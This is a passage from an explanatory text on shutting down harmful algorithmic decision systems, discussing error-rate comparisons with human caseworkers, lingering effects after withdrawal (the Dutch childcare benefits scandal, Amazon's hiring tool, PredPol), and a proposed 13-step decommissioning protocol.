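The argument against abandoning a harmful system is that people may be left with no replacement, or with one that is no better. The eating-disorders association had dismissed its helpline staff shortly before it shut down Tessa, the chatbot it had intended to send people to instead, so the shutdown also removed the helpline's planned substitute. In Arkansas, thousands of people waited while the state could not use RUGs, and Ginger Elder lost the care she had received under RUGs when its successor was introduced. People are also not reliably fairer than software. In Michigan,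 44% of fraud accusations were wrong even with human review, and caseworkers who decide alone can be tired, inconsistent or prejudiced in ways that no log records.

The arguments for both positions are stronger than the evidence for them. Johnson and colleagues recorded whether owners ended a system, and sometimes what the owners did for its victims, but did not measure whether later decisions were better. The delays in Arkansas show that the state had no working alternative to the algorithm. That is as much a reason to prepare an alternative before a shutdown, for example in a continuity plan, as it is to keep the algorithm.

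It helps to ask first whether people would still object if the system never made a mistake. The Brooklyn tenants presumably would. Measuring accuracy further could not settle their dispute, because it is about whether the landlord may use the system at all, which a court, a legislature or the tenants themselves have to decide. Most objections to the benefit tool are about its mistakes. Many of its critics would be satisfied if it stopped refusing people who qualify, though not those who think a person should judge every claim.

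When a tool's errors are the reason for ending it, its error rate should be compared with that of whatever would actually replace it, because general arguments about machines and people can't show which would make fewer errors. At the invented rates used earlier, four wrong assessments in every 1,000 get past the caseworkers. Ending the tool would more than double the number of wrong decisions if caseworkers deciding by hand would get ten in 1,000 wrong, but would halve it if they would get two wrong.

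The authorities could compare the two methods using the same blind recheck of old claims that estimates the tool's error rate. A senior panel would settle each disagreement without knowing which method gave which answer. The authorities would need about 3,000 claims, or 15 from each authority, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between four and ten errors in 1,000. The recheck would miss errors that both methods make on the same claim, but these would not affect the comparison.

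An overall error rate would still not be enough. The tool might make fewer mistakes in total but make most of them about foster families, and a wrong refusal does more damage to someone who cannot appeal. The authorities would also need to know whether Company B's proposed repair works on the claims that the tool used to get wrong, and when it will be ready. To give the company a fair chance to repair the tool without letting the work go on indefinitely, they could decide in advance to stop using it if it still misreads foster-care letters by the end of March.

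### What outlasts a shutdown

Turning a system off does not undo its past decisions. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses the term in the title for the institutional, social and technical effects that remain after a system goes out of use. There are six kinds, and Frimpong attaches to each a question that an auditor could in principle answer. For the benefit tool they would be roughly these:

- Legitimacy: do people distrust the authority even if the tool never assessed them?
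- Accountability: can the authority name the person responsible for putting things right?
- Capability: can caseworkers still decide claims competently by hand, given that skills may fade while a system is in use?
- Data: do claimants' files still contain the tool's classifications?
- Procedure: do caseworkers still follow routines that assume the tool's output?
- Equity: are particular families still suffering because of its decisions?

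Problems in the data are easy to confuse with problems in the procedure. Suppose the tool once marked a foster mother's file "undeclared income". If a caseworker finds the label three years later and treats it as fact, the problem is in the data, and deleting the label would solve it. If the office still sends everyone with a foster-care letter to the fraud team because the tool used to, the problem is in the procedure, and correcting the files would not solve it.

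The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-documented example. According to Frimpong, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possibly fraudulent claims, and treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. (SyRI, a fraud-detection system that a Dutch court stopped in 2020, was a separate program under the social affairs ministry.) Frimpong cites a parliamentary committee's 2020 report, *Ongekend Onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), as finding that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and puts the number of wrongly accused families at about 26,000. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

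The consequences continued after the algorithm was discontinued. Families went into debt or bankruptcy. Frimpong, citing Amnesty International, reports that youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. He attributes the removals to the financial and administrative damage, but we cannot tell from the number alone how many of those children would have stayed at home without the accusations. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Compensation was slow. Johnson and colleagues write that the government paid €30,000 to every falsely accused family, but according to Frimpong, government reports in 2021 showed that payments had reached fewer than half of the recognised victims.

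Frimpong finds equity, legitimacy and accountability effects in this case, but offers no evidence on skills, records or routines. So even the best-documented example covers only half of the typology. It is also hard to say how much of the damage the algorithm caused. It flagged claims, but officials decided to pursue the families and demand the money back, and they could have continued without it.

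Amazon's hiring tool left much less of a record. Frimpong, citing Reuters, writes that the company developed a program between 2014 and 2017 that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The program had learned from ten years of hiring decisions that had mostly favoured men, and it marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon gave up the project when it could not reliably remove the bias. Recruiters had looked at the recommendations but had not relied on them alone, and a reduced version apparently stayed in limited use into 2018.

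Nobody outside Amazon knows whether the tool changed how its recruiters read CVs afterwards. No independent auditor examined it, and the company has published no review. To find out, a researcher would need to compare shortlists from before, during and after the trial. Frimpong accepts that any lasting effect is an inference, and uses the case only to show that such effects are plausible. The case does show a limit of abandoning a system, because the tool had learned to prefer men from people's past hiring decisions, and scrapping it did not by itself change the hiring process.

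Johnson's cases more broadly support the idea that harm continues after a system is discontinued. Most owners who abandoned an algorithm after using it did not review its past decisions. For example, the researchers knew of no employer that rescreened rejected CVs. One exception was in Britain, where exam boards withdrew the grades that an algorithm had assigned to A-level students in 2020 and used teachers' assessments instead. Idaho's settlement also let people keep the care budgets they had before an algorithm's cuts. Few owners paid compensation, and none paid it for non-financial harm such as distress.

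A product can also remain in use after a customer abandons it. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 SoundThinking, another police-technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property, and SoundThinking still maintains versions of the predictive-policing software. Frimpong's six questions would not cover this, because they concern the institution that gave up the system, not the vendor's next customer.

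### A proposed shutdown protocol

Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol, numbered 0 to 12, for closing down a system. For each step, an organisation would have to produce evidence that an auditor could check. The right-hand column applies the steps to the benefit tool.

| Step | What the organisation does | Benefit example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defines what triggers withdrawal, and records who authorised it | The head of service signs a decision that cites the error rate |
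| 1 | Preserves the system's outputs, logs and data | Company B saves every assessment with its date and model version |
| 2 | Records what the system was for and how people really used it | The authority notes that some staff also used it for disability claims |
| 3 | Reviews incidents and near misses | Staff collect flags, complaints and successful appeals |
| 4 | Checks records for contamination | Staff search files for labels that came from the tool |
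| 5 | Looks for routines that assume the system | Managers compare procedures from before and after its introduction |
| 6 | Assesses whether staff can do the work | Caseworkers decide test claims by hand |
| 7 | Assesses lost trust and unequal harm | The authority checks which groups the tool wrongly refused |
| 8 | Keeps appeals and redress open | Claimants can still challenge an old refusal |
| 9 | Names someone responsible for the remaining risk | One officer answers for unpaid claims |
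| 10 | Corrects what it has found | Staff delete false labels, retrain and pay arrears |
| 11 | Tells the public what went wrong and what has changed | The authority publishes an account and writes to the families affected |
| 12 | Keeps the lessons for future purchases | The next contract requires usable logs |

The early steps determine how much work the later ones take. In two years one authority's tool assesses about 500,000 claims, and at the invented rates about 2,000 wrong assessments get past its caseworkers. Rereading every file at five minutes each would take over 41,000 hours, or about 22 years for one person working full time. If the saved records show that the fault affects only the 1% of claims with a foster-care letter, only 5,000 files need rereading, which would take about 420 hours. But Company A may delete its logs after 30 days, and once it retires the model, nobody can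 rerun an old claim to see what went wrong. Step 1 therefore has to begin while the tool is still running.

Frimpong proposes the protocol but reports no trial of it, so nobody yet knows whether organisations that followed it would find more of the harm or repair it sooner. Frimpong also identifies a serious problem with incentives. Organisations that withdraw a failed system often avoid assigning blame, because an admission can cost them money in court. Step 9 asks them to record who is responsible, which creates the evidence most likely to be used against them. A company that did this voluntarily would bear a cost that its less candid competitors avoided.

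Frimpong therefore expects the protocol to work only if regulators or large customers demand it as a condition of a licence or contract, and if the law gives some protection to people who report failures honestly. Aviation has reporting systems that separate reporting a mistake from punishment for it. Such protection would need careful limits in a benefit office. A caseworker could reasonably be spared discipline for reporting that the tool misread letters, but it would be much harder to justify shielding the authority from the claims of families who went without money, since the protocol is partly meant to secure their compensation.

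The protocol also suits a single organisation better than a supply chain. The authority can search its own files and test its own staff, but only Company B can preserve the tool's workings, and only Company A knows what it changed in the model. If Company B discontinues the tool because it is going bankrupt, it may have no engineers left to preserve anything. When the authority first negotiates the contract, while Company B still wants its business, it can require Company B to provide regular copies of the records and help with a shutdown.
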